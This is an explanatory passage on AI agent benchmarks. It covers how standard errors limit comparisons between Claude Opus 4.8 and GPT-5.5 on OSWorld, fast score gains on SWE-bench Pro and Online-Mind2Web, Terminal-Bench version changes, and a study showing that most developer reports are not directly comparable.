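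A harder benchmark can widen the gap in points between two agents without separating them more reliably, because it may have fewer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 4.7 points on OSWorld-Verified, or about 1.6 standard errors. On OSWorld 2.0 it led by 7.6 points in full completion, but with 108 tasks instead of 361, that is only about 1.5 standard errors. The new benchmark left far more room for improvement and clearly separated strong models from weak ones, but measured in standard errors, it was no better at separating these two. More tasks would help, but one run of Claude Opus 4.8 on all 108 already cost about $7,800.

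Scores on some of the newer benchmarks rose quickly. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 80.3 percent. On Online-Mind2Web, the best human-graded score went from 61 to almost 98 percent in 16 months. OSWorld 2.0 is further from saturation so far. Partial-credit scores are approaching 80 percent, but the best agents listed fully complete less than half of the tasks. The listings include few models released since September, so the best agents of December 2026 may already do better.

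The command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench has gone through versions even faster. Snorkel AI reported in August 2026 that top agents had reached 84 percent on version 2.1 and that the best model scored 43.5 percent on version 3.0. Terminal-Bench's leaderboards have since added versions 4.0 and 4.1, with top scores of 64.8 and 71.2 percent. These figures don't show how much agents improved after August, because each version has a different set of tasks.

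Dong, Zhan and Hu found the same problem in 57 reports that seven developers published with their leading models between 2024 and 2026. Only about a third of the agent results in a typical report used the same benchmark, version, set of tasks and harness as the developer's previous report. For the rest, readers could not tell how much the new model had improved by comparing scores from the two reports.
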